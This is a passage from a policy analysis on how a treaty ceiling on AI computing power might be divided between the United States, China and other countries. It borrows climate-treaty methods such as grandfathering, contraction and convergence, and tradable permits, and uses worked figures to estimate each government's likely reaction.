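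In the climate talks, reviews are supposed to close such a gap over time. Five-yearly reviews would be too infrequent for compute, because at 2.5-fold growth a year the stock would increase almost a hundredfold between them. Even between quarterly reviews, it could grow by about a quarter. Loose pledges would also do more damage than in climate, because American officials would see any excess in China's pledge as a loss of their lead and would probably loosen their own in response.

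Self-set ceilings have the advantage that a president could probably accept them without Senate approval. But the next president could drop them just as easily, as the American withdrawals show.

### Which group China would join

China has belonged to the less constrained group in every climate and ozone treaty. It is outside Annex I and counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol. It still describes itself as a developing country, although its premier said in September 2025 that it would not seek new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations.

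China's income gives this description some support. Its GDP per person was about $13,600 in 2025, just below the world average of $13,800 and less than a sixth of the American figure. The World Bank's line between middle and high income was $14,005 per person in 2023, measured by a slightly different statistic. Under a treaty that used this line, China could therefore move from middle to high income within a year or two.

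Chinese companies probably own more AI computing power than those of any country except the United States, but they own only 0.8 H100-equivalents per thousand people, about a third of the world average. A list of countries bound by a limit would therefore include China if it were based on total compute or on who builds the most advanced models, but not if it were based on compute per person. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, treats the United States and China as the two main "frontier AI states".

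Chinese scholars also disagree about whether China belongs to the "Global South", even within one Fudan University centre. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对*, an article on state-led AI in developing countries, call China a natural member. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, define the Global South as the countries outside the core of the AI supply chain and rule-making, and group China with the United States and the European Union as technologically advanced. They also report that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. A Chinese negotiator could use these figures to claim that even the second-largest power is far behind.

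On Claussen and McNeilly's three measures, China would fit best in their middle group, which acts now but differently, because it has a middling income and a large total stock of compute. The International Court of Justice's view that a country's status can change also counts against any permanent exemption for China, at least in climate law.

A treaty between only the two powers could differentiate by exempting China from cuts. The estimated stocks for mid-2026 are 25 million for the United States and 1.8 million for China. Under a joint ceiling of 20 million, the United States would make all the cuts and keep 18.2 million, about 10 times China's 1.8 million. Dividing the ceiling by GDP at market prices would give China 7.7 million. Kyoto's exemption was valuable to China because it left room for growth, which an exemption from cuts would not do if it also froze China's stock.

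### Access to AI in return for restraint

Countries that accept little compute may want something else in return. Annex II of the climate convention and the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund are versions of this bargain, and writers on AI have proposed several more.

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to speed up other countries' access to the gains from AI. Supporters may want to help poorer countries grow, let them develop their own technology, or win partners for a frontier state's foreign policy. In pursuing that last aim, a frontier state could make access conditional on following safety rules. The benefits can be inputs such as computing power and data, the use of finished AI systems, or money from AI companies' profits or taxes.

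Under a compute ceiling, sending chips abroad uses up the recipient's allowance and gives it hardware that it could still use after leaving the treaty. Renting out computing power or access to models leaves the chips where they are. If the United States set aside 5 per cent of its grandfathered allowance for users elsewhere, they would have access to 780,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of what all owners outside China and the large American companies held at the end of 2025. Giving money carries the least security risk, but it doesn't reduce the recipient's dependence on foreign technology.

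Dennis and colleagues acknowledge several problems with the offer. Markets may spread the benefits anyway, in which case it would add little. Leading states may refuse to share, or use their control of access to force poorer countries into unwanted policies. Wider access could also spread dangerous abilities or speed up the race between developers. A treaty could reduce the risk of coercion by guaranteeing access for as long as a country complies. Without that guarantee, a country that gave up its own chips would be more dependent than before.

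Stauffacher thinks the bargain decides whether a treaty is possible. He notes that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take part in none of the main international AI governance initiatives, and he expects most countries to reject rules that seem meant to stop them from catching up with the leaders. He compares the exchange with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose Article IV promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. Many developing countries believe the nuclear powers never fully kept this promise, so he wants access to AI to come early and with funding. He suggests open models that anyone can adapt and shared regional computing centres. The Trump administration's decision to leave the Green Climate Fund, reported by AP, gives poorer countries another reason to ask for payment first.

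United Nations bodies have made milder versions of the same proposal. *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, suggests a global hub for AI skills and technology transfer. The hub would be modelled on the Climate Technology Centre and Network, which gives developing countries technical help under the climate convention. A later UNCTAD policy brief, *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence* (2025), criticises the fact that a handful of countries lead AI governance. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) would put risk management and fair access into one framework with annexes that governments negotiate. In July 2024 the General Assembly had already called on rich countries to close the AI gap, in a resolution sponsored by China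 and supported by the United States (Fortune, 2024). These proposals offer help without asking for a limit on compute in return, so they are evidence of demand for access but not of what countries would give up for it.

Benefit sharing could help bring in countries with few chips, but it would do little to settle the split between the two largest holders, the United States and China. The Montreal Protocol's fund worked because a refrigerator maker in Ghana could switch to another chemical and still sell refrigerators. Similarly, access to a model running abroad may serve a hospital or bank in Ghana nearly as well as owning chips. But access to American models would not satisfy the Chinese government, which wants computing power that Washington cannot switch off.

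No author, Chinese or otherwise, appears to have applied common but differentiated responsibilities by name to a limit on compute. The nearest case is a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which recommends an overhauled version of the principle for AI and climate change. It concerns emissions from computing, so it would divide responsibility for AI's carbon but leave open how many chips each country may hold. Cai and Guan make a similar proposal without using climate terms. They recommend "phased governance pathways" for countries with little capacity, and international funding to help them evaluate models and obtain computing power. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's combination of extra time and money, but it applies to rules for using AI, not to a ceiling on chips.

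## Mixed formulas and tradable permits

Negotiators can also build extra time into the formula. Under a plan called contraction and convergence, each country starts with its present share of emissions and moves gradually towards an equal amount per person, while the total limit falls. The plan mixes grandfathering with per-capita allocation, and negotiators decide how quickly the second replaces the first.

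### Contraction and convergence

Aubrey Meyer, a professional musician, co-founded the Global Commons Institute in London in 1990 and developed the contraction and convergence plan there. According to the institute's *Contraction & Convergence*, India introduced the plan to the climate talks in 1995, and the African countries formally proposed it in 1997. Official advisers to the British and German governments later recommended it. The institute also claims that the Kyoto conference agreed to the plan in principle, but the American remark it quotes, that the plan "contains elements for the next agreement", is much weaker.

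Contraction sets the total for each year. Convergence sets the shares:

$$s_{i,t} = \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right) g_i + \frac{t}{T}\, p_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the country's share of emissions at the start, $p_i$ is its share of world population, $t$ is the number of years since the start, and $T$ is the number of years until shares are equal per person. *Convergence formula*, a guide to an interactive emissions model, gives the same rule as a yearly step. With ten years left, a country closes a tenth of the gap between its emissions share and its population share. The next year it closes a ninth of what remains, so every step is the same size.

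In the table, a hypothetical compute treaty starts in 2027 with the ownership shares from the end of 2025. The worldwide ceiling stays at 20 million H100-equivalents, so only the convergence year changes the result.

| Convergence year | US, 2030 (millions) | China, 2030 | US, 2035 | China, 2035 | US, 2040 | China, 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 2037 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
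| 2047 | 13.4 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.6 |

All three versions end with the same allowances, but in 2030 the American allowance is twice as large with the latest date as with the earliest. China's allowance would overtake the American one in 2032, 2036 or 2044, depending on the version. China gains only 2.3 million of the 14.7 million that the United States gives up, and other countries get the rest. If the two were the only parties, China would get everything the United States gave up and would overtake it in 2033 on the ten-year path.

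### Why the convergence year matters so much

Meyer (2000), in *Keeping the climate in the common treasury*, uses a total budget of 680 billion tonnes of carbon. Convergence by 2020 instead of 2100 would move about 100 billion tonnes (15 per cent) of this budget from high emitters to low emitters. The Global Commons Institute suggests a date between 2020 and 2050, about a third of the way through a hundred-year budget, and offers early convergence as compensation for rich countries' past emissions.

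A falling limit makes the convergence date more important, because countries use most of the budget in the early years, when shares are still close to the old ones. If the limit falls in a straight line to zero and shares converge over the same period, two-thirds of the budget follows the old shares. If convergence takes half as long as contraction, 42 per cent does.

The effect could be extreme for compute. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a ceiling meant to hold ability constant would have to fall at the same rate, and two-thirds of all the computing it ever permitted would take place in the first year. The grandfathered shares would govern 95 per cent of the total if shares converged to equality over ten years, and 78 per cent if they converged over two. A government that accepted grandfathering now in return for equality later would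 receive an equal share only when almost no computing was still permitted.

In their reply to Robiou du Pont's work on fair shares, Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues (2018) argue that emissions have to fall so fast that a gradual transition leaves nearly half of the remaining carbon budget grandfathered, even under rules that climate studies label "equal per capita" or "capability". Tom Athanasiou had been more forgiving of grandfathering in *Curbing Climate Change* (2007), written with Paul Baer, his colleague at the American group EcoEquity. Baer and Athanasiou accept that a period of grandfathering can protect high emitters from an economic shock, but insist that this protection must be limited and give way when it conflicts with protecting the poor.

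The shock is also smaller if countries can trade allowances. A high emitter with a small allowance can keep its power stations running and buy allowances to cover the difference, so, as Kartha and colleagues point out, the claim that faster cuts are technically impossible doesn't justify the slow transition. The remaining objection is the cost of those allowances.

The shape of the path gives negotiators another way to help high emitters. *Convergence formula* includes an exponential version, in which shares move slowly at first and quickly at the end. With its default setting and a ten-year convergence, the gap closes by less than 6 per cent in the first five years. The United States would still have 14.7 million H100-equivalents after five years, compared with 8.2 million on a linear path. A delegation could therefore concede an early convergence year and recover most of what it gave up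 by securing the exponential path.

### Fixed weights on population, output and past use

A formula can also keep the same mixture for good. If $w_g$, $w_y$ and $w_p$ are the weights on past holdings, GDP and population, and they add up to 1, a country's share is

$$s_i = w_g\, g_i + w_y\, y_i + w_p\, p_i$$

where $y_i$ is its share of GDP. The next table uses GDP at market prices.

| Weights (holdings / GDP / population) | US, worldwide ceiling (millions) | China, worldwide ceiling | US, two-party ceiling | China, two-party ceiling |
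|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 13.1 | 1.6 | 16.6 | 3.4 |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 9.3 | 2.3 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| a third each | 7.3 | 2.6 | 11.6 | 8.4 |

Under a worldwide ceiling, moving ten percentage points of weight from population to past holdings gives the United States about 1.5 million more and takes about 230,000 from China. Moving the same weight from population to GDP gives the United States 450,000 more and leaves China's allocation almost unchanged, because China has about 17 per cent of both the world's people and its output. China therefore has a strong interest in keeping the weight on past holdings small, but hardly any in how the rest is divided between population and GDP. India and most poorer countries would push for more weight on population. In a treaty between only the United States and China, China would care a great deal about that division, since each ten points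 moved from GDP to population would give it another 830,000.

The main attraction of weights is that they give negotiators something to trade. But the real effect of a mixed formula can be hard to see, as Baer and Athanasiou's appraisal shows. Vattenfall, a Swedish power company, proposed in 2006 to share out emission permits by GDP, with corrections for poorer countries. A country at half the world's average income or less would get 25 per cent more permits per unit of GDP, and one at twice the average or more would get 10 per cent fewer. Poor countries would face no limit until their income reached about $11,000 per person.

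These corrections were much smaller than the differences they were supposed to offset. Baer and Athanasiou found that, among countries with below-average incomes, emissions per unit of GDP ranged from under half the world average, in Brazil for example, to over one and a half times it, in Iran. Without another correction, a minimum rate of cuts for industrialised countries, Sweden would have received more than twice what it emitted. The plan also set a maximum rate of cuts for industrialised countries but not for others. In Vattenfall's own projection, India's allowance would begin to fall steeply around 2025 while the American one declined gently, although Indians would be emitting only a quarter as much per person as Americans.

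An index can combine measures of each country's duty to cut emissions instead of its claim to a share of them. Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha (2007), in *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World*, combine each country's wealth with its emissions since 1990. They exclude income below $9,000 per person a year, and the emissions that go with it, so that poor people do not add to their country's share of the duty. Under this index, the United States would bear 34.3 per cent of the world's duty to cut emissions, China 7.0 per cent and India 0.3 per cent.

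For emissions, a formula based on wealth and responsibility protects poorer countries. If the same percentages were used to divide a cut of 12 million H100-equivalents from the estimated mid-2026 stock, the United States would lose 4.1 million, a sixth of its chips, and China would lose 840,000, nearly half of its chips. A formula for compute would need its own measure of responsibility, and its weight on wealth would still work against China, as the ability-to-pay rule does.

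### How a sale works

So far each allowance has also been the amount a country may use, but with trade a country can use more or less than its allowance. Suppose, with invented earnings, that an American company makes $10,000 a year after electricity from each H100-equivalent it already owns, but lacks permits to run some of them. India has spare permits. An Indian company could make $8,000 a year from a chip, but it would first have to buy one for about $31,000. Spread over five years, the chip costs $6,200 a year, which leaves $1,800 a year.

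Both sides gain at any price between $1,800 and $10,000 a year. If India sells a million one-year permits at $5,000, it receives $5 billion and the American chips keep running. The number of chips running worldwide stays within the ceiling.

Who receives the permits first doesn't affect their final use, so long as everybody can trade freely and the payments do not change what buyers can afford. The allocation rule then determines only who pays whom. Under equal shares per person, the United States would be about 14.7 million permits short of its grandfathered allowance. Buying them at $5,000 each would cost about $74 billion a year, or about 0.25 per cent of its GDP. That is a large bill, but without trade its companies would have to switch off 95 per cent of their chips.

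Free permits are therefore a gift of money. Baer and Athanasiou call the value recipients get from free, scarce licences a "scarcity rent", and note that the European carbon market brought windfall profits to power companies, including Vattenfall. Under equal shares, China would receive permits for 2.3 million more chips than it legally owns, and this surplus would be worth $11.6 billion a year at the same price.

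Trade can also spoil the bargaining over allowances. Jörg Haas of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, explains why in his foreword to Baer and Athanasiou's *A Brief, Adequacy and Equity-Based Evaluation of Some Prominent Climate Policy Frameworks* (2008). When governments bargain over their limits without an agreed principle and can sell what they don't use, a government earns money if it promises little and easily meets its promise, but has to pay if it promises a lot and fails. Every government therefore has a reason to promise less in each round of talks, as Russia's surplus under Kyoto had already suggested. A formula agreed in advance removes much of that incentive.

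### Two permit schemes for AI companies

Two proposals from 2026 apply permit trading to AI. Both give or sell permits to companies, and neither sets national shares.

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, would limit the computation available for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would identify those runs by their size and by signs of capability, set a total for each period, and require developers to hold tradable permits. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. If $x_j$ is the computation that developer $j$ uses and $m_j$ its multiplier, the cap is

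$$\sum_j m_j x_j \leq L$$

With a multiplier of 0.8, a developer planning a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP needs permits for $8 \times 10^{25}$, and with a multiplier of 1.5 it needs permits for $1.5 \times 10^{26}$. Safety work therefore reduces what a developer spends on permits. The physical amount of computation is no longer fixed, and rises as developers earn better ratings. This flexibility is sensible if the aim is to limit risk, but it would alarm a government that was monitoring its rival's computing power.

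Christoph would auction permits and share the benefits by spending the revenue on audits, testing facilities and safety research in countries that lack them. He gives no sums. An H100 running at its full rated speed performs about $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in a year, so if permits cost $5,000 per chip-year, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would need about $16 million of permits. A hundred such runs would raise $1.6 billion, while auctioning permits for all 20 million H100-equivalents would raise $100 billion. A tight cap on the largest runs would push the price up, but a scheme that covers only those runs would probably not fund large transfers to poorer countries.

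An auction also avoids the dispute over national shares of permits, but it creates one over the revenue. The permits go to the highest bidders, which at present would mostly be American companies.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, have different aims. They want to reduce AI's energy use and help universities and small companies compete. Their limit applies to inference and leaves training alone, so it would do nothing by itself to stop a dangerous model from being built. They would hand out permits free, because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad, a problem they call "AI leakage". Each company's allowance is

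$$A_i = O_i \times B \times C_i$$

where $O_i$ is the amount of computation it performs, $B$ is a benchmark for the power that each unit of computation should need, and $C_i$ is an adjustment that the regulator can raise or lower.

Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation, the benchmark is 0.9 units of power per unit of computation, and the adjustment is 1. Each company gets 90 permits. The more efficient company needs 0.8 units of power per unit of computation, so it uses 80 permits and can sell 10. The other needs 1.2, which would take 120 permits, so it has to buy 30 or do less computation. Together they are 20 permits short, and if other companies have none to sell, at least one of the two has to cut back.

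Bornstein and Bedi prove that, in their model, companies use less computation under their permit scheme than without it. The running cost per unit is $a$, the permit price is $b$, and $k$ describes how quickly extra computation stops improving performance. A company's best amount of computation falls from $(k/a)^{1/(k+1)}$ to $(k/(a+b))^{1/(k+1)}$. If $k$ is 1 and permits cost as much as running the chips, the fall is 29 per cent. Because companies can trade permits, a company's allowance appears in neither expression and does not affect how much computation it uses.

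The proof covers one year at a fixed permit price. Over several years, the benchmark method works like an intensity target, since a company that performs more computation gets more permits later. With the world's stock of compute growing 2.5-fold a year, total permits could grow greatly even if the benchmark became stricter every year. The scheme rewards efficiency well but would be a poor model for a limit on total computing power.

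### The European carbon market's surplus

The first years of the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, are a warning to anyone setting up another. In Christoph's short account, regulators gave out too many permits, prices crashed, and critics said the experiment had failed. Regulators then tightened the cap. Emissions from the companies covered have since fallen by about 47 per cent, though he does not separate the market's effect from other causes, such as cheaper wind and solar power.

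A small surplus is enough to cause such a crash. If companies hold 100 permits and need only 96, nobody has to buy one, and the price falls towards zero unless companies can save the spare permits for later. Member states set the early totals for their own industries, so each government had a reason to be generous.

A compute market would probably start with a surplus of permits for the same reason, and because nobody has an exact count of the chips. But the surplus might not last as long. If the ceiling were set 50 per cent above the world's stock of chips, and the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach the ceiling in a little over five months. The surplus would last longer in countries that have permits but can't get chips.

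If countries could save permits, as Bornstein and Bedi allow, that surplus would become a security problem. With equal shares and its present chips, China could save 2.3 million one-year permits each year. After three years it could lawfully run 10.4 million H100-equivalents for a year, more than half of the world's ceiling, if it had the chips by then. A safety treaty would probably have to cancel unused permits at the end of each year, although saving keeps prices from collapsing in an ordinary permit market.

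The European remedy also depended on institutions that could tighten the cap for all member states. Between the United States and China, any tightening would need the agreement of the country that would have to give something up.

### Whether a rival would sell

When one German factory sells a carbon permit to another, it only has to consider the price. A government selling compute permits to a rival also has to consider what the rival will do with the extra computing power. If $v_b$ and $v_s$ are the economic value of the permit to the buyer and the seller, $g$ is the buyer's strategic gain and $h$ is the strategic harm to the seller, both can gain from a sale only if

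$$v_b + g > v_s + h$$

If the gain and the harm were equal, they would cancel out and the permit would go to whoever earned more from it. But governments often fear falling behind more than they value getting further ahead, as Japan's naval planners did when they treated the difference between 60 and 70 per cent as decisive.

Under a two-party ceiling shared out by GDP at market prices, the United States may run 12.3 million H100-equivalents and China 7.7 million. China owns only 1.12 million, so the American lead in running chips would be 11 to 1. If China sold 3.4 million permits, American companies could run all the chips they owned at the end of 2025, and the lead would return to 14 to 1. At $5,000 a permit, China would earn about $17 billion a year, less than a tenth of one per cent of its GDP. Beijing seems unlikely to accept such a trade.

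China might accept chips instead of money. If the United States gave it a million H100-equivalents for 2 million permits a year, Americans could run 14.3 million and the Chinese 2.1 million. Both would have more computing power than without the deal, but the American lead would shrink to less than 7 to 1. Officials in Washington who care mainly about the lead would refuse, and those who care about what American companies can produce might agree. The world would also be running 3 million more chips, so it would be safer if the deal failed.

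Buyers also have reason to hesitate, because countries would probably sell permits for a year at a time, and a seller could refuse to renew them during a crisis. American companies would then have to switch off chips, much as Chinese companies could lose access to American cloud services today.

In a worldwide treaty, most of the permits for sale would come from countries other than the United States and China. Under equal shares, those countries would have about 12.4 million more permits than chips. The United States could buy permits from India, and China could bid against it just to leave them unused. At $5,000 each, China could keep a million American chips idle for $5 billion a year if the price did not rise. The price would rise once both governments were bidding for strategic reasons, and poorer countries would gain from that.

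A treaty could prohibit trade between the two rivals, or limit how many permits a country may buy from anyone. If a country could buy no more than a quarter of its own allowance, the United States could buy 210,000 permits under equal shares, but it needs more than 14 million. With so little trade allowed, the allocation rule would again determine how many chips each country could run.

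## How Washington and Beijing would read each rule

The table lists, in millions of H100-equivalents, the allowances that the earlier formulas produce from a ceiling of 20 million. The figure in brackets is the change from what each country's companies owned at the end of 2025, which was about 15.7 million for the large American companies and 1.12 million for Chinese ones, excluding smuggled and rented chips.

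| Rule | US, worldwide ceiling | China, worldwide ceiling | US, two-party ceiling | China, two-party ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering, by owner | 15.6 (−0.1) | 1.1 (0.0) | 18.7 (+3.0) | 1.3 (+0.2) |
| Equal amounts per person | 0.8 (−14.9) | 3.4 (+2.3) | 3.9 (−11.8) | 16.1 (+14.9) |
| GDP at market prices | 5.4 (−10.3) | 3.4 (+2.3) | 12.3 (−3.4) | 7.7 (+6.6) |
| GDP at purchasing power parity | 2.9 (−12.8) | 3.9 (+2.8) | 8.6 (−7.1) | 11.4 (+10.3) |
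| Cuts in proportion to GDP per head | 13.3 (−2.4) | 1.7 (+0.6) | – | – |
| Same amount for every state | 0.1 (−15.6) | 0.1 (−1.0) | 10.0 (−5.7) | 10.0 (+8.9) |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 3 | – | – | 12.5 (−3.2) | 7.5 (+6.4) |
| Fixed ratio of 9 to 1 | – | – | 18.0 (+2.3) | 2.0 (+0.9) |
| China may grow to the world average per person | 13.3 (−2.4) | 3.4 (+2.3) | – | – |
| Convergence by 2037, position in 2030 | 11.1 (−4.6) | 1.8 (+0.7) | 14.2 (−1.5) | 5.8 (+4.6) |
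| Weights of 50% holdings, 25% GDP, 25% population | 9.3 (−6.4) | 2.3 (+1.1) | 13.4 (−2.3) | 6.6 (+5.5) |
| Each government sets its own | 15.6 (−0.1) | 3.9 (+2.8) | 18.7 (+3.0) | 16.1 (+14.9) |

The row for cuts by GDP per head starts from the estimated world stock in mid-2026, because at the end of 2025 there was almost nothing to cut. In the last row each government picks the rule that gives it the most, so the pledges together exceed the ceiling.

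Both countries have added chips since the end of 2025. Compared with the mid-2026 estimates of 25 million for the United States and 1.8 million for China, every American allowance in the table is a cut, and the smallest cut is a quarter. Grandfathering would also leave China with less than it already has.

Neither government has commented on any of these formulas. The reactions below are inferences from what officials have said about AI, chips and emissions, and from how each country has bargained before.

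### What American officials want to keep

President Trump's executive order on AI of January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His government titled its action plan that July *Winning the Race*. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he puts the American lead over China at between one and two years and adds, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

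He was probably talking about the lead in AI models, which is much smaller than the lead in chips. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, cites Stanford University's AI Index figures for Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers from two models. On those figures, the best American model would beat the best Chinese one only about 55 per cent of the time. The American lead in owned computing power was 14 to 1 at the end of 2025.

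Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty would give up an American lead. This must mainly be the lead in models, because American companies would keep their chips. A limit on computing power shared out by population would take away most of those chips but let the companies keep their trained models. Trump's remarks in September suggest he would refuse both treaties.

Other officials describe a more modest aim than dominance. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" but insisted on "a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He was speaking about the region's military balance, not about computing power. Applied to a two-party ceiling, his standard would allow any split that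 left the United States clearly ahead, including 5 to 3. Only grandfathering and perhaps 9 to 1 would meet the stricter standard of dominance.

The administration has not put protecting the American lead above every other goal, either. In January it agreed to license H200 sales to China that could have narrowed the lead in chips considerably. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, has since complained of a "paucity of orders" from China. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* also reports his view that American laboratories must keep their technological advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

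### The case against counting and capping

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the most direct American case against limits of this kind. Their publisher is the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank near Washington. They object to treating AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and no inventory would change. (By their own note, the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this argument, from a conversation with one of them.)

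They also think the same rules would bind the two countries unequally, because American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this with German rearmament in breach of the Versailles Treaty and with Soviet treaty breaches during the Cold War. They say China wants AI arms control because it can cheat and because it is behind, so slowing everyone else helps it.

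The phishing example is a good objection to limits on what models may do. A ceiling on holdings is easier to check, because an inspector only has to know that a chip exists and whose total it counts against. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy relies on much the same knowledge, because nobody can enforce the strict controls they want on chips, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild" without tracking the hardware. They cite a smuggling case in Singapore and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Those cases are as much a problem for export controls as for a treaty.

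If export controls leak, China gains some chips but the United States keeps all of its own, whereas if China cheats on a treaty, American companies will already have switched off some of theirs. Under a 5:3 ratio, a million hidden Chinese chips would reduce the American lead from 1.67:1 to 1.47:1. Someone who expects cheating on that scale has a reason to prefer export controls, even if inspectors could find most of the chips.

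The claim that China gains by slowing others holds only under some sharing rules, or if China cheats. Under grandfathering, if China complied, it would stay at one fourteenth of the American total for as long as the treaty lasted. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the West's control over chipmaking has a half-life of five to ten years. An American supporter of grandfathering could use that figure against them, because a country whose advantage is likely to shrink has good reason to lock it in by treaty now. They would presumably answer that China would break the treaty once it could catch up without one.

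American opinion outside the administration is also divided. UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress* reports that lawmakers plan to use the annual defence bill to track licensed chips and to stop Chinese companies from getting restricted ones through the cloud. This tracking would give a later treaty some of the inventory it lacks. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A government that shared her view might care less about the ratio, because it would mainly fear the technology itself.

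### What Chinese officials ask for

China's central statement is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain.

"Equal rights" could be turned into several different formulas. Read literally, a right that does not depend on size gives every state the same amount. Under a worldwide ceiling, that amount would be less than a tenth of the computing power Chinese companies already own. Under a ceiling covering only the United States and China, the two countries would get equal amounts. Equal rights for every person would give China more than equal rights for every state under either ceiling. The most natural reading may be a right to grow without anybody's permission,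 which is incompatible with a ceiling.

Nothing in China's later proposals suggests that it wants a ceiling. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and an action plan calling for more data centres and computing power around the world. Dodge and Hochberg see the organisation as a way for China to spread American technology and slow down the United States. A more charitable reading is that Beijing is offering poorer countries the access they have asked for, in return for influence over the rules. On either reading, China would find it awkward to sign a treaty that stopped most countries from adding chips, unless the treaty gave them allowances too.

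Chinese officials are most specific when they criticise chip controls. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that on 4 December the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused unnamed countries of creating a "technological iron curtain". The Commerce Ministry had already complained that America's November rule on rented computing power violated understandings between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures. It then extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* interprets as a decision to keep the trade truce for now.

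The November rule could also reduce China's grandfathered allowance under a worldwide ceiling. The Straits Times cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from foreign data centres by the end of 2027 and another 7 per cent from smuggling. If Chinese companies lose their rented chips before the counting date, the allowance falls from 2.8 million to 1.8 million on the widest count. A Chinese negotiator would therefore want a counting date before the rule took effect. An American negotiator could reply that China has no claim to keep compute it obtained by getting around export controls.

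Chinese companies are also moving to domestic chips. Gulf News reports that Alibaba is training its next flagship model on chips it designed itself, and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Together with the weak demand for H200s, this suggests that Beijing now puts independence ahead of quantity. Beijing would probably resist a limit on factory output, such as the MIRI draft would allow, even more strongly than a low allowance. Under a low allowance, China could still expand its chip industry after the treaty ends, whereas a limit on factories would leave it dependent on American suppliers.

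### Freezes, gifts and the rules in between

Grandfathering is the only rule in the table that an American president could present as a straightforward win, since it preserves the 14 to 1 lead. American companies would still have to switch off some of their chips. Chinese officials would say the rule freezes the American lead in place. They could add that it would turn American export controls, which they consider illegitimate, into treaty law that China itself had signed.

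A ratio of 9 to 1 would look a little better in Beijing, because China could grow from 1.12 million to 2 million. But it would still hold China permanently to a smaller number than the United States, like the one Japanese officers resented in the naval treaties. American critics would attack the ratio as a retreat from 14 to 1.

Dividing the limit by population would give China four times the United States' allowance, and dividing it by GDP at purchasing power parity would give China 1.3 times as much. Washington would see either as a gift to its rival, and arguments about fairness are unlikely to change that. An equal split between the two countries would fail in Washington for the same reason, since Trump says the country is leading "by a lot" and intends to stay there. Beijing could easily defend all three rules at home. An equal split might suit it best, because it would recognise China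 as an equal power, whereas dividing a worldwide limit by population would give India a slightly larger allowance than China.

Whether a rule favors China also depends on how many countries sign. If the world divided the ceiling by GDP at market prices, the United States would give up 10.3 million H100-equivalents and China would gain only 2.3 million. The other 8 million would go to other countries, much of it to American allies. On the IMF's figures, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia have a combined GDP of about $34 trillion, which would entitle them to about 5.9 million. Together, the United States and these allies would have 11.3 million, more than three times China's 3.4 million. If only the United States and China signed, the same rule would give the United States 1.6 times China's allowance. An American official who counts allies' chips as friendly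 should therefore prefer a worldwide treaty, although it would require a far deeper cut from American companies.

The two-party version of the same GDP rule, the 5-to-3 ratio and the mixed formula all leave the United States ahead, by between 1.6 and 2 to 1. All three also let China multiply its holdings by about six or seven. American officials could tell the public that the United States stays first, and Chinese officials could say the result recognizes China's economic weight. Opponents in Washington would point to the roughly six million extra chips that China would be allowed to run.

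China could not use most of that allowance at first, because its factories would take many years to make enough chips to fill it. An American negotiator could use this to reassure Congress, but Chinese negotiators would know it too and would ask for chips or the machines that make them. The hardest part of such a deal would then be a trade in equipment, which no allocation formula covers.

Cuts in proportion to GDP per head would be hard to sell in both capitals. American opponents would say that their country was giving up nearly half its chips and China hardly any. Chinese opponents would say that the United States, the richer country, would still have eight times as much computing power as China.

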